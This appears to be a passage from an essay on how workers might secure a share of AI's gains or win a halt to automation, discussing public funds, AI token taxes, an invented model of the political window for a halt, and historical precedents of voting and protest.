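A basic income and an ownership stake would reduce inequality in similar ways, but workers have more reason to trust the stake. A basic income depends on politicians continuing to collect the tax and hand over the money. To take away a stake that people already own, politicians would have to pass a law to confiscate it. The problem with stakes is that people sell them. In 1992 Russia began giving every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people, short of money, sold theirs for very little, and a few buyers ended up with much of the country's industry. A government could forbid sales, but then a stake would be worth only the dividends that others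 decide to pay.

A public fund avoids the problem of sales. Alaska's fund, built from oil money, has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. Residents' right to vote did not stop the governor from cutting the payment by about half, to $1,022, when the state faced a budget gap in 2016, and Alaska's Supreme Court upheld his decision the next year.

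Writing the dividend into a constitution would make it harder to cut. A US amendment needs the approval of two thirds of both chambers of Congress and 38 of the 50 states, so one that shared AI's gains would be at least as hard to win as a halt. Repealing it would take the same majorities. The amendment would still rely on judges to interpret it and on officials to carry out their rulings, and Louisiana's Black voters lost their protection at that stage.

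Timing may matter more than the form of the promise. Irwin and colleagues want governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so. They propose a percentage tax on customers' bills for tokens, the units in which companies charge for AI. Governments would collect the tax where people use AI, so countries without AI companies would also get some money. Passing the tax now would make it the default, and opponents would then need the agreement of everyone with the power to block a repeal.

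None of these safeguards would work for long if the people they protect could not respond to a breach. Workers might trust a fund more if it held voting shares in the AI companies, or if a body they elect controlled some of the chips. Owners have more to lose from these arrangements than from a tax, so they would probably resist them harder.

### A window for a halt

If sharing isn't credible, workers have to win a halt while they still can, and that opportunity might be narrow. As an invented example, suppose that support for a halt starts at 30 per cent and rises by half a percentage point for each percentage point of work that AI takes over, and that workers' leverage is the share of work AI hasn't taken over.

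support = 30 + half of the percentage automated

leverage = 100 − the percentage automated

If a halt needs 50 per cent support and 40 per cent leverage, it is possible only when AI has automated between 40 and 60 per cent of work.

| Work automated | Support | Leverage | Possible at 50% support? | Possible at 65% support? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 40% | 80% | No | No |
| 40% | 50% | 60% | Yes | No |
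| 60% | 60% | 40% | Yes | No |
| 70% | 65% | 30% | No | No |

If a halt needs 65 per cent support, perhaps because it has to survive a filibuster or a veto, it never becomes possible, because by the time enough people want it, they have too little leverage left.

How long the opportunity lasts depends on the speed of automation. Workers would have four years to use it at five percentage points a year, but only one year at 20 points, in which case it could begin and end between two congressional elections.

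Foresight would widen the window. Suppose automation advances five percentage points a year and people respond to the level they expect in five years, which is 25 points higher. Support then reaches 50 per cent when AI has automated only 15 per cent of work, and 65 per cent when it has automated 45 per cent. The window at the lower threshold would run from 15 to 60 per cent automation, and even the higher threshold would be within reach, between 45 and 60 per cent. This is a reason to warn people early instead of waiting for job losses to unite them.

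The example depends heavily on how leverage falls. If a strike by the last few essential workers could stop everything, as at one of the firms whose strike costs were estimated in the last section, leverage would stay high until AI took over the final task. A halt that needed 65 per cent support would then be possible from 70 per cent automation until automation was almost complete.

Support for a halt might not keep rising, either. People who had already lost their jobs to AI might be living on payments funded by its profits, and a halt could reduce their income. A government that shared just enough of those profits could therefore keep support below the threshold until workers had lost their leverage, then stop sharing. Economists have no agreed measure of the share of work that AI has automated, so nobody can say where today's economy stands on this scale.

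### Votes, divided owners and blocked roads

The simplest objection to this pessimism is that people can still vote after losing their jobs. If an elected government will carry out what voters choose, a halt needs only enough public support, not leverage, and people could order one even after AI had taken most of their work. Retired Americans have little labour to withdraw, but politicians treat them with great care. In 2005 President George W. Bush, newly re-elected and with majorities in both chambers, tried to divert part of Social Security into private accounts, but Congress never voted on the plan.

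Pensioners have advantages that displaced workers might lack. Most workers expect to retire, and many have retired parents, so they defend pensions on behalf of people like themselves. Workers also fund the system through payroll taxes. On the other hand, displaced workers could become a majority, which pensioners have never been.

The powerful also sometimes share power without being threatened. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves think fear of revolution explains the extension of the vote to poorer men much better than its extension to women, which changing values probably did more to bring about.

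A rival explanation for why elites extend the vote is that one faction wants new voters to help it defeat another. In 1867 Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives, who had just helped to defeat a modest Liberal reform, passed a bolder one and roughly doubled the electorate. AI's owners are also divided. Some have paid for rival election campaigns, some need customers with wages to spend, and a company that had fallen behind might welcome a law that stopped the leader. Any of them could need voters as allies. But owners might also settle their differences with each other, and a faction that wins with workers' help can ignore their interests afterwards.

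People can also disrupt a country without striking, so those without jobs can do it too. From 17 November 2018, the yellow vests blocked roundabouts, motorways and fuel depots across France in protest at a planned fuel tax rise. Many had jobs, but they mostly protested at weekends and withheld very little labour. The government cancelled the rise within three weeks. Data centres depend on power lines, cables and water supplies, which are hard to guard everywhere.

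Drago and Laine reply that AI could help governments spot and stop a revolt, with cheap drones doing what soldiers might refuse to do. They add that a government can take back its concessions once people go home. Ova's model suggests that people would go home fairly soon. In it, they revolt after a sharp fall in living standards but gradually get used to it. If their anger halves every two years and starts at eight times the level that brings people into the streets, it drops below that level after six years. Ova estimates that real opportunities for revolution last about four to nine years.

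Ova's calculation covers only a single shock. If AI instead took jobs one occupation after another, each round of losses would bring new people to the protests, and some of those displaced earlier would still be angry enough to join them.
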